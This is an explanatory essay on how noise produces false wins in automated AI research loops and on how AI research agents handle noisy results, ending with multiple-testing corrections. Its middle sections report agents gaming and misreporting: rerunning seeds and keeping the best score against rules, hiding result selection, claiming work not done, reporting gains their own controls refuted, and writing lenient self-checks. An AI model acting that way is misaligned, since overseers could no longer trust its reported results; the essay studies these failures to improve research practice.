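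Miao and colleagues use such logs to calculate an *m-value*, the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data, chosen by an agent, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If researchers picked their analyses without regard to the result, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05. Of the human reports on immigration, 13.5% did, as did 40% of those with statistically significant results. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents consider, though a different agent gave nearly the same ranking.

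The agent runs behind these m-values cost about $100, because the agents only reanalysed existing data. In model training, testing another analysis path can require another training run. But a laboratory that saves its models can rescore them with other metrics, benchmark subsets and checkpoints for very little compute, to check whether a reported gain depends on one of those choices.

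## What happens when later experiments build on a false win?

In a search loop like Karpathy's, an accepted change becomes part of the program, and its score becomes the one to beat. Every later experiment starts from that program, so one lucky run can distort hundreds of decisions. If a laboratory instead tests thousands of ideas against one fixed baseline, a false win is one wrong result and doesn't affect the other tests.

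### Two ways to score the incumbent

Suppose an agent tries a series of changes that have no effect, and keeps each one whose score beats the current version's. *PEAR* (2026), a paper on tuning commercial search systems, calls this rule *keep-if-better*. The number of useless changes the agent keeps depends on where the current version's score comes from.

If the agent re-runs the incumbent for every comparison, it compares two fresh runs of equally good programs, and each is equally likely to win. It therefore keeps about half of the changes, or about 63 of 126 and 350 of 700.

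Karpathy's loop instead stores the score that the incumbent got when it won, so a new change must beat every earlier score. If all the programs are equally good, each of n scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the latest is the highest with probability 1/n. The baseline supplies the first score, so the first change is kept with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and the 126th with probability 1/127. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of useless changes the agent keeps, which is about 4.4 in 126 trials and 6.1 in 700.

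Chance alone could explain six of the roughly 20 changes that Karpathy's agent kept in 700 trials. It could explain more if some of the changes were large real improvements. After a large improvement, the score to beat is no longer an unusually lucky one, so the next useless change again has a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the one after that a 1/3 chance, and so on. Five large improvements spread evenly over 700 trials would raise the expected number of useless changes kept to about 26. Real searches also include harmful changes, which rarely set records, so the true number is probably lower.

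The total gain is more trustworthy than the number of wins. The final incumbent's score cannot include more luck than the luckiest run in the search had, which averages 2.6σ for 127 runs. Gao and colleagues estimated σ on Karpathy's task at 0.0007 in one analysis and 0.0010 in another. If the noise was similar in the overnight run that VentureBeat described, luck would account for at most about 0.003 of the 0.028 fall in the loss.

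### Lock-in

Storing the incumbent's score lets in far fewer useless changes, but luck inflates the stored score more with every record. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) call it *lock-in* when an incumbent's lucky score may block later improvements. The table shows how strong this effect can be when a single run tests a real improvement of σ.

| Useless changes tried so far | Accepted if the incumbent is re-run | Accepted if its score is stored | Average luck in the stored score | Chance that a real gain of σ beats the stored score |
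|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.6σ | 31% |
| 126 | 63 | 4 | 2.6σ | 7% |
| 700 | 350 | 6 | 3.1σ | 2% |

An agent that re-runs the incumbent keeps its 76% chance of accepting a change that raises the score by σ throughout, but it also has a 24% chance of accepting one that lowers the score by σ. Suppose one idea in twenty helps by σ, a third of the others hurt by σ, and the rest have no effect. The average trial then lowers the program's true quality by about 0.04σ. If the mix of ideas stayed the same, the program would lose about 5σ over 126 trials, even though every accepted change had shown a gain when tested.

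Theorists have also analysed whether to re-score the current solution in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution through random changes. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) re-scores the current solution in every round, in case an earlier lucky score made it look too good. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) recommends the opposite for a simple algorithm that keeps one solution at a time, because that algorithm tolerates more noise if it keeps the first score. These proofs concern strings of bits and noise that flips some of the bits before scoring, so they do not settle which rule suits training runs.

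Lock-in may have affected one of Gao and colleagues' experiments. They gave a single-agent loop an incumbent with a stored loss of 0.9777, and it accepted none of its next 100 changes. If those changes had no effect and the stored score was an ordinary measurement, the chance of no acceptances would have been 1 in 101. Either most of the changes hurt, or the stored score was lucky. Gao and colleagues think the changes hurt, because the agent kept adjusting settings already close to their best values. Their team of agents, starting from the same incumbent, accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, but one of the seven was a "noise-floor recalibration of the starting champion", which appears to have been a new measurement and not a new idea.

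A laboratory can remove the luck from a stored score by running each new incumbent several more times and storing the average of the fresh runs. But a change with no effect then has an even chance of beating that average with a single run, so the laboratory must also require a minimum margin of improvement. Without the reruns, the stored score, inflated by luck, acts as an unplanned margin that grows over time.

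### Experiments with self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model sees its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores the new versions on the same set of questions every round and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The noise comes from the choice of questions, not from training seeds.

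In their model, a rewrite's measured gain is its true gain plus two errors. All four rewrites share one error, because they face the same incumbent on the same questions, and each also has an error of its own. If the true gains have standard deviation s and the individual errors have standard deviation e, the best of four rewrites overstates its gain on fresh questions by an average of

1.03 × e²/√(s² + e²)

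where 1.03 is the average of the largest of four draws from a standard bell curve. The overstatement is larger among accepted rewrites, because most rewrites are harmful and need luck to pass.

The model also gives the best threshold for a single decision. If the true effects of rewrites have mean μ and standard deviation s, and each measured gain has an independent error with standard deviation E, the loop should accept gains above −μ × E²/s². Accepting every positive measured gain is therefore best only when μ is zero. In a pilot run with a small model on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by answer type, μ was −9.4 points after the first round and s was 7.1. If a rewrite changes whether one answer in ten is correct, the threshold is about 12 points (two questions) when the loop tests on 16 questions, and 0.7 points when it tests on 256.

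Hu and Tang tested the model with several versions of Qwen, a family of open language models. They scored instructions on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used for selection. After the first round, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction. For changes accepted in the first round, the average overstatement with 16 questions was 9.1 points, compared with a predicted 9.0, but the predictions for individual tasks were wrong by up to 6 points.

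Their main experiment had a plan written in advance and covered four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds each. After 20 rounds with 16 selection questions, the loop's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, a task of sorting customers' messages to a bank, the selection score with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The larger question set also produced better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

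They then compared four acceptance rules:

- Greedy acceptance keeps the best rewrite if it shows any gain.
- McNemar's test keeps it only if its lead over the incumbent is significant at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm chooses a winner on half of the questions and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.
- The Bayes gate estimates each rewrite's true gain, using results from a pilot run, and keeps the best one if its estimated and measured gains are both positive.

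The table shows the held-out gain over the starting instruction, in points, with 16 selection questions.

| Task and model size | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion parameters | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

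No rule beat greedy acceptance overall. Averaged over the four rows, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points behind it and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test did badly on TREC because the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction usually helps there, and 16 questions are too few for the test to confirm the gain. In eight runs with the larger model, the test accepted one change in total. Strict rules prevented harmful changes but also rejected good ones, which hurt more on a task where good ideas were common at the start.

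The evidence for lock-in itself is weaker. With 16 questions, changes accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model, which assumes fresh questions. Lock-in would produce this smaller overstatement, because the incumbent's luck is subtracted from every challenger's measured gain. In separate runs that scored every rewrite on the held-out questions, the share of rewrites that appeared to improve on the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that truly improved fell only from 50% to 16%, but most of those late improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. Hu and Tang also drew new questions every round in one setting with three seeds, and this did not raise the final gain.

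Training experiments may suffer more from lock-in than Hu and Tang's loops, because a training run with a new seed inherits none of the luck that came from the incumbent's seed. In Hu and Tang's loops, a rewrite resembles the incumbent and is tested on the same questions, so it can inherit some of the incumbent's luck.

### When agents share a false win

Gao and colleagues use the term *champion pollution* for a team of agents accepting a false improvement into the program they share. Later changes are then compared against a corrupted baseline, so the error compounds. A harmful change can corrupt the code, and a change that won by luck can corrupt the stored score. In one run of their system, three of the seven improvements were only 0.0004 to 0.0006, less than one σ, even though the system checks small gains with a second seed.

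Sharing an incumbent reduces the number of false wins but spreads each one to every agent. Suppose 20 agents each try 126 useless changes. If they work separately with stored scores, they accept about 88 changes in total, or four or five per agent. If they share one incumbent, they accept only about seven in total, but every agent builds on all seven. The shared incumbent's stored score is then about 3.5σ too good on average, and a real improvement of σ has less than a 1% chance of beating it with one run.

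*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 936 agents worked for twelve weeks and shared their papers and messages. In controlled trials within that study, agents that could see one another's scores explored less and clustered on whichever approach took the lead first, which need not be the best one. If 20 agents each try a different direction once and all the directions are equally good, the top score will be about 1.9σ above the average by luck alone.

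Other experiments show similar crowding. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analysed 10,000 experiments by agents that shared a leaderboard. The entropy of their configurations, a measure of variety, fell from 2.8 to 0.8 as they converged on one pretrained model, then rose to 3.8 when their instructions forced them to diversify. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents tried to improve a language model. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same collection of reasoning examples as their main training data, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. They looked at only 43 of 447 available data sets, and their later attempts to diversify failed.

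Crowding can be useful, because agents can converge on an approach that works. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that a team of ten agents that shared discoveries scored 79.0 on a network node classification task, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. Teams also did better on most of the other tasks. Agents in these teams agreed with a named colleague more than three times as often as they disagreed. This copying helped small teams but made large ones converge on one solution.

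Agents that work in isolation waste runs on duplicate experiments, but the duplicates are also independent tests. When Gao and colleagues cut all communication between six agents, five of them found the same improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. The duplicates used about a third of the budget, and they gave much stronger evidence for the change than if five agents had built on a single shared score.

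### Good ideas that one bad run eliminates

An unlucky run can make a real improvement look useless, and other agents who see the result in a shared log are then less likely to try it again. In the running example, the one-run plan misses 330 of its 400 real improvements, and the eight-run plan misses 18 of 50.

A failed single-run test is weak evidence against an idea. Of the 7,550 ideas the one-run plan rejects, 4.4% are real improvements, compared with 5% of ideas before any testing. Of the 920 ideas the eight-run plan rejects, 2% are real improvements. If a log marks all of these only as failures, a reader cannot tell a nearly uninformative result from a fairly reliable one.

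Agents often treat the "accepted" and "rejected" labels on earlier experiments as settled. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a loop that accepts a candidate only if it beats the best stored loss. Its prompt tells the model to use these labels as "ground truth" about which earlier advice worked. If the loss is noisy, that instruction leads the model to base later proposals on noise.

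Gao and colleagues' agents keep a registry of dead ends and may not propose a value inside a rejected range unless they explain what is different. This saves compute when the rejection was right, and many rejections were clear, with losses more than five σ worse than the incumbent's. But the registry also contained two changes that lost by less than half of σ, which was about 0.0010. One changed the limit on the model's output scores and lost by 0.0003, and the other changed how the model encodes word positions and lost by 0.0004. These differences could easily have been noise, but the agents recorded a mechanism for each failure, such as the limit cutting off informative scores.

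A change that worsens one incumbent can also improve a later one. In that run, widening one type of layer from a ratio of 4 to 5 raised the loss by 0.0024. In another run, which had no agents dedicated to analysis, the same ratio was accepted as an improvement after other agents changed the training schedule. Three of the seven improvements in that second run came from directions that another team had closed or skipped.

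### Re-testing wins and re-opening failures

A laboratory can find false wins in the current program by removing one accepted change at a time and checking with fresh runs whether the score gets worse. This tests whether each change still helps alongside everything that came later, which adding it to the original program would not test. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since 20 changes have more than a million combinations.

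For a stack of 20 changes, the laboratory could run the full program 36 times and each of the 20 versions with one change removed eight times, for a total of 196 runs. The standard error of each comparison is σ√(1/8 + 1/36), or 0.39σ. With a 5% one-sided test, the laboratory would confirm a real improvement of σ about 82% of the time and a useless change 5% of the time. It should drop unconfirmed changes one at a time and re-test the rest after each removal, because if two changes provide the same benefit, removing either one alone makes no difference but removing both does.

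We have little direct evidence on how well this works for automated research. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they applied each small refinement to the best version at the time and never tested how the refinements would combine in a different order.

A check that uses less compute measures the combined effect of all the changes but cannot identify which change is false. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 questions used in its search. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, although the typical true gain was only about 6 points.

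Laboratories can also encourage agents to return to neglected ideas. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents for nearly 12 days on a shared record of experiments. After five days of concentrated search, they added displays of neglected branches and told eight agents to read them first. Within a day, agents began exploring a neglected part of the model. The study had no comparison group, so the displays may not have caused the change.

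Near misses are the best failures to re-test. In the one-run plan, an idea with a measured gain of 2σ, just short of the threshold, has a 10% chance of being a real improvement. That is twice the chance for an untested idea, so re-running the near miss is a better use of a run than trying something new. An idea that measured σ worse than the incumbent has a 2.4% chance. To tell these cases apart, agents need a log that records each idea's measured gain, its number of runs and the incumbent it was compared with, not just a "fail" tag.

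## How well do AI research agents handle noise?

An agent that handles noise well measures σ before trusting a gain, repeats near misses and re-tests changes it has already accepted. Some agents do all of this unprompted, while others drop an idea after one bad run. The AI company Prime Intellect published the most detailed evidence in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026).

### 153 attempts at one task

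Prime Intellect asked agents to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed validation loss in as few steps, or weight updates, as possible. The agents mostly worked on the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into weight updates. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best claimed human result was 2,600. The 153 agent runs used 18 models, and each run had eight GPUs for up to eight days but no internet access. A record counted only if the average of eight training runs passed a threshold that luck alone would pass about once in a thousand tries.

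Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and Kimi K3 reached 2,930. At the other end of the range, GPT-5.5 reached 3,234 and Kimi K2.7 reached 3,240. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the best ones ran and interpreted their experiments better.

The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too large. An agent that relied on it would have set its bar too high and rejected some small real gains. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs cluster at the top of the results table. Measuring the noise may not have caused the better results, because stronger models may be more likely both to measure it and to do well.

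In 42 runs, the agent also discovered the hardware noise that remains when the seed is fixed, which the instructions left out on purpose. This noise was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several agents began comparing recipes on a shared seed. If the scores of two recipes have correlation r across seeds, one run of each on the same seed gives a difference with standard error

σ√(2(1 − r))

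instead of σ√2. With r at 0.5, the shared seed is worth as much as doubling the runs, and with r at 0.9 it is worth ten times as many. But a small difference between repeats of one recipe does not prove that r is high, because a new recipe may respond differently to the same seed. An agent has to check by running both recipes on several seeds. The method would also fail on tasks like Sahu and Pandey's, where results varied widely even with the seed fixed.

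Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one seed and took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs. These models also discarded small gains that missed the threshold on their own, which hurts when gains add up. Four changes worth 0.5σ each would together improve a recipe by 2σ. With eight runs per side, each change tested alone would pass a 5% test only 26% of the time, while all four tested together would pass 99% of the time.

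Stronger models ran borderline candidates on three seeds and used eight only when their noise estimate justified it. After each accepted change, they removed the older changes one by one and dropped any that no longer helped. They also retested failed changes when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by re-tuning a setting called β2 under a newer recipe, and Fable 5 gained 31 steps from a single late retest. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that each hurt alone but helped together, which a search that tests one change at a time would miss.

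Even a strong model sometimes decided quickly. Kimi K3 used a small simulation to improve the coefficients in one part of the optimizer, tried them in a single training run, and rejected them when the loss rose by 0.0021. The margin in the acceptance rule implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs. If the baseline was also a single run, on a different seed, a harmless change would raise the loss by at least 0.0021 about one time in eight. If the two runs shared a seed, the evidence would probably be better.

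An earlier Prime Intellect experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), shows more of the bad habits. Two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks in May. They set new records in every session where they could build on known ideas. But they often tested a new optimizer without first re-tuning basic settings such as the learning rate, so they may have abandoned good ideas too early. The GPT-5.5 agent also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, when the loss could not yet be compared with a full run's.

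The agents in that experiment rarely removed old changes unless asked. When the researchers had the Claude agent do a thorough round of removals and some re-tuning, the record improved by about 20 steps because some parts of the recipe had been making it worse. People intervened about 100 times, though many times only to check what an agent was doing.

### How much of the ranking is luck?

Prime Intellect's benchmark is noisy. Two runs of the same model, with the same software around it, differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours of agent time, 43 after 100 experiments and 40 after 300,000 tokens of output. The company therefore started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one.

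Reporting the best of three runs makes every model look better than it typically performs. If two runs differ by 54 steps on average and the results follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three beats a typical run by about 40 steps. The recipes are still real improvements, since each passed the eight-run check, but a laboratory that ran Fable 5 once should expect a worse result than the published one.

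Reporting the best of three runs makes each model look better by about the same amount, so this bias mostly cancels when models are compared, but the noise does not. The difference between two best-of-three results has a standard deviation of about 50 steps. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was at 3,010 steps and Opus 5 at 3,045, a gap that luck could easily produce. GPT-5.5 was at 3,234, much too far behind for luck to explain. Kimi K3's results in two software environments differed by 44 steps, less than the usual gap between two identical runs after a day.

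The final records are harder to compare because the runs had different lengths. Fable 5's record took 8.7 days and Opus 5's took 2.9. Prime Intellect also compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal output, and the same two led each time.

Other tests of agents need far more than three repeats. On one coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart takes 39 to 113 runs. The ranking of agents also reversed when the underlying model changed.

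### Do agents read their own results correctly?

*Open-Endedness Bench* compares the conclusions agents logged for each experiment with the recorded scores. In eight runs of a speedrun task like Prime Intellect's, only 16% of the experiments that agents read as improvements had beaten the run's best score so far, compared with 1% of those they read as no improvement. The agents' conclusions were therefore somewhat informative, but most of the improvements they claimed were false.

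That is close to the 85% false share in the one-run plan of the running example, although the two figures measure different things. The benchmark counts a win as real if its logged score beat the best so far, so it would count a lucky run as real. It could also count a claimed win as wrong if the agent only meant "better than the version I started from".

On the speedrun task, 194 of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments built on a win that was not real. On a second task, designing computer chips, experiments that the agent called improvements beat the best score no more often than experiments it did not comment on (29% versus 31%).

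Some agents also select results in ways the rules forbid. *Open-Endedness Bench* found four violations by OpenAI's GPT models in 91 runs where agents had to improve a small language model by further training. In three of the four, the agent reran one recipe with other seeds and kept the best score. Prime Intellect had seen similar behavior in earlier runs, where models abused the number of samples to pass a statistical test, so it fixed the number of runs and the seeds.

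Picking the best of many nearly identical runs can account for most of a claimed gain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each data set. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch AI removed the selection that the task did not allow.

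An agent can run the right control and then ignore the result. In one project in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent tested whether adding embeddings (lists of numbers that represent something such as a text) improved a model's predictions. It planned two controls, one with shuffled embeddings and one with different random seeds. Both changed the result as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying its claim, but it reported the gain in its abstract without applying the rule.

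After a built-in reviewer objected, the agent rewrote its main result to say it had not established a gain from the embeddings. In another draft, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that gave different results. The reviewer could reproduce the reported numbers in every project, so the experiments ran as described and the errors were in how the agents interpreted and reported the results.

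### What 936 agents did with negative results

*A Society of AI Scientists*, the twelve-week study in which 936 agents shared their work, gives a broader view of how agents report results. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, credits the paper to Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, who posted it on the preprint site alphaXiv in November. According to Maier, the study began in one human-run laboratory, grew to five and then to 35, and produced 936 papers with code and data. People chose the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most experiments used open language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

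Only 22.6% of the papers reported that their main hypothesis was supported. This share would be much higher if the agents had published only successes, so they evidently did not hide their failures. It is unclear from this figure whether the unsupported hypotheses were wrong or the experiments were too small to confirm them. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication.

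The agents were much worse at interpreting failures than at reporting them. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. If an agent runs a change and its baseline three times each and measures a gain of exactly zero, the 95% interval still extends 1.6σ in each direction, so a real gain of σ remains quite possible.

The agent can conclude that a gain is smaller than d only if the measured gain is well below d. If the measured gain is exactly zero and the agent tests at the 5% level, 1.645 × σ√(2/k) must be less than d, where k is the number of runs per side. Ruling out a gain of σ then takes at least six runs per side, and ruling out 0.5σ takes at least 22.

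Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings. One hit a limit on how often it could call a model, plotted the thousands of resulting errors, and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Similarly, the weaker models in Prime Intellect's test attributed crashes in their own code to the idea they were testing.

The agents were more reliable when they ran code. Some audited papers by recalculating the main results from the stored outputs, and every result they checked matched. These audits only checked the arithmetic, so a paper's conclusion could still be wrong. A guest editor at a journal the agents had founded turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The headline conclusion was overturned for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. We can infer little about the whole collection from these rates, because the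 referees had already found fault with these papers.

### Papers that do not match their experiments

Results look worse when the agents must write a full paper to a scientist's specification. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-up projects to their own papers. The 15 projects covered fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted every project with no time limit, and an AI judge graded the 135 papers against the scientists' conditions, including rules for honest reporting.

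None of the papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The text did not match the code or protocol in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not done in 68. At least 23 papers came from projects that used held-out data during development, which inflates the final score. The check is strict, since a single violation fails a paper, but when Lee and colleagues relaxed it to require only 90% of the conditions, six of the nine agents still had no passing paper.

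Most of these failures concern record-keeping and honesty more than noise, but a reader can't correct a score for luck without knowing which runs produced it. The judge found required files or records inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. Depending on the project, the required material included the results of each seed or a plan dated before the final runs.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test several settings at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs using the same faulty schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs finished. The agent kept relying on the program in later reviews.

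Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand to see what kind of errors these were. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers. They then built a stricter program that certifies a number only when the surrounding text points to the right result, and applied it to 99 papers.

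| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check, of 15 | Numbers certified by the stricter program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 14% |
| The other six agents | 0 each | 8–17% |

The last column gives a lower bound because the program misses many traceable numbers. The column covers only four papers by GPT-6 Astra and seven by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 stands out because it passed 86% of the judge's traceability checks, while the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge may have checked only a few headline figures.

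The count of 114 failing papers also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first. If the same were true for all 135, about two thirds would still fail.

Older systems had similar faults, but stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which roughly 80% of coding agents' tasks contained fabricated or invalidated results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code in which three of four research ideas failed and agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. Karpathy's loop, from March 2026, drew each conclusion from a single run, although the loop's design required this.

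### What separates good conduct from poor?

Prime Intellect gave every model the same rules and GPUs, and the models differed widely in how they treated noise. On the further-training tasks in *Open-Endedness Bench*, the model explained a median of 43% of the variation in an agent's research habits, such as whether it stated a hypothesis before testing it, while the task explained 7%. Newer models also did better on *Into the Unknown*, where four of Claude Opus 5.5's papers passed the integrity check and none of Opus 5's did. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the model, because each company's models usually ran in that company's own software.

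Written instructions do not reliably make agents follow good research practice. Lee and colleagues told every agent the rules in advance, and most of the resulting papers still broke them. The agent with the shuffled embeddings ignored a rule it had written itself. However, bad instructions did make conduct worse in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues.

Agents have less room to cheat when software enforces the rules. In Prime Intellect's August test, the agents could not change the seeds, the number of runs or the program that accepted records. Hourly audits by an AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports, and the company eventually switched the monitor off. The fixed rules may partly explain this result, but the models were also newer than those in the earlier runs.

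Credit for negative results seems to affect what agents publish. In the 936-agent study, agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Maier describes no comparison group, so other changes during the twelve weeks could have contributed. Agents also misread null results at a high rate, which suggests that equal credit does not teach them to interpret those results.

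A laboratory could also reward the plan before any result exists. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that agents compete for a limited pool of compute through calls, reviews and grants. If each grant depends on the proposal and not on past wins, an agent has less reason to search for a lucky score afterwards.

### Are agents better or worse than human researchers?

The most direct comparison favours the agents on rigour, but it relies on weak judges. The 936-agent study matched 202 of its papers with human preprints from the same months, and two Gemini models rated them on a ten-point scale without knowing who wrote them. The agents' papers scored about two points higher on experimental rigour and on how well their claims fitted the evidence, while the human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’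 outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly described the agents' research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance.

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges also read only the text, so they may have rewarded careful wording whether or not the analysis was sound. In the same study, all 21 text-only judges tested failed a simple check with scrambled text, and text-only referees often raised the same objection to a flawed draft and its corrected version.

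Human researchers make many of the same mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that checked about 250,000 p-values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane reported in *Nature* in 2019 that about half of 791 articles in five journals wrongly took non-significance to mean no effect. The agents' 68% is higher, but it comes from abstracts in a different field, so the gap may reflect how the mistakes were counted.

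No agent reached the human record of 2,600 steps in Prime Intellect's speedrun. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and that record. The human record came from a community whose members could build on each other's published entries, while the agents worked alone without the internet. The comparison therefore measures the quality of the final recipe and can't show whether people or agents waste fewer runs on noise.

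*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. These were expert judgments of each project as a whole, and two papers are too few to estimate a rejection rate.

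Human machine-learning research also produces many improvements that do not hold up, as the two studies of transformer modifications showed. Their results are not directly comparable with the 84% false-win figure from the agents' speedrun logs, because the transformer studies retested published methods in new code, while the agents' claims concerned a single program and included rough working notes that a person might never write down. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same program, GPUs and noisy scores, and log every decision.

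## Which statistical corrections suit a continuous stream of experiments?

An agent that measures σ carefully and reports every failure will still accept useless changes if it runs enough tests at a 5% threshold. Statisticians correct for this by making the threshold stricter. How much stricter depends on which error the laboratory wants to limit and on whether it knows in advance how many tests it will run.

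### No false wins, or only a small share of them

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of accepting at least one useless change in a set of tests. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the share of accepted changes that are useless, averaged over many repetitions of the search. The share counts as zero when a search accepts nothing. A family-wise limit of 5% allows only one search in twenty to contain any false wins, while an FDR limit of 5% allows about five false wins in a list of 100.

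Suppose an agent tests ten changes and gets the p-values below. Seven are under 0.05, so without correction the agent would accept those seven changes. The last three columns show the limits under three standard corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
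| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0260 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0280 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.0900 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.3500 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.7200 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

*Bonferroni* divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, and accepts one change. Even if all ten changes were useless, the chance of accepting any would be at most 10 × 0.005, or 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

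*Holm* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. It accepts three changes and gives the same family-wise guarantee. If u of the ten changes are useless, at least u changes remain when the procedure reaches the first useless one, so the limit there is at most 0.05/u. The chance that any of the u useless changes has a p-value below 0.05/u is at most 5%.

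*Benjamini–Hochberg* controls the FDR. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/10, finds the largest k that meets its limit, and accepts every change up to that rank. Here it accepts six changes, including the fifth, which misses its own limit, because the sixth meets its limit. The limits are set this way because, if all ten changes were useless, about 10 × k × 0.005 p-values would fall below the k-th limit, which is 5% of k.

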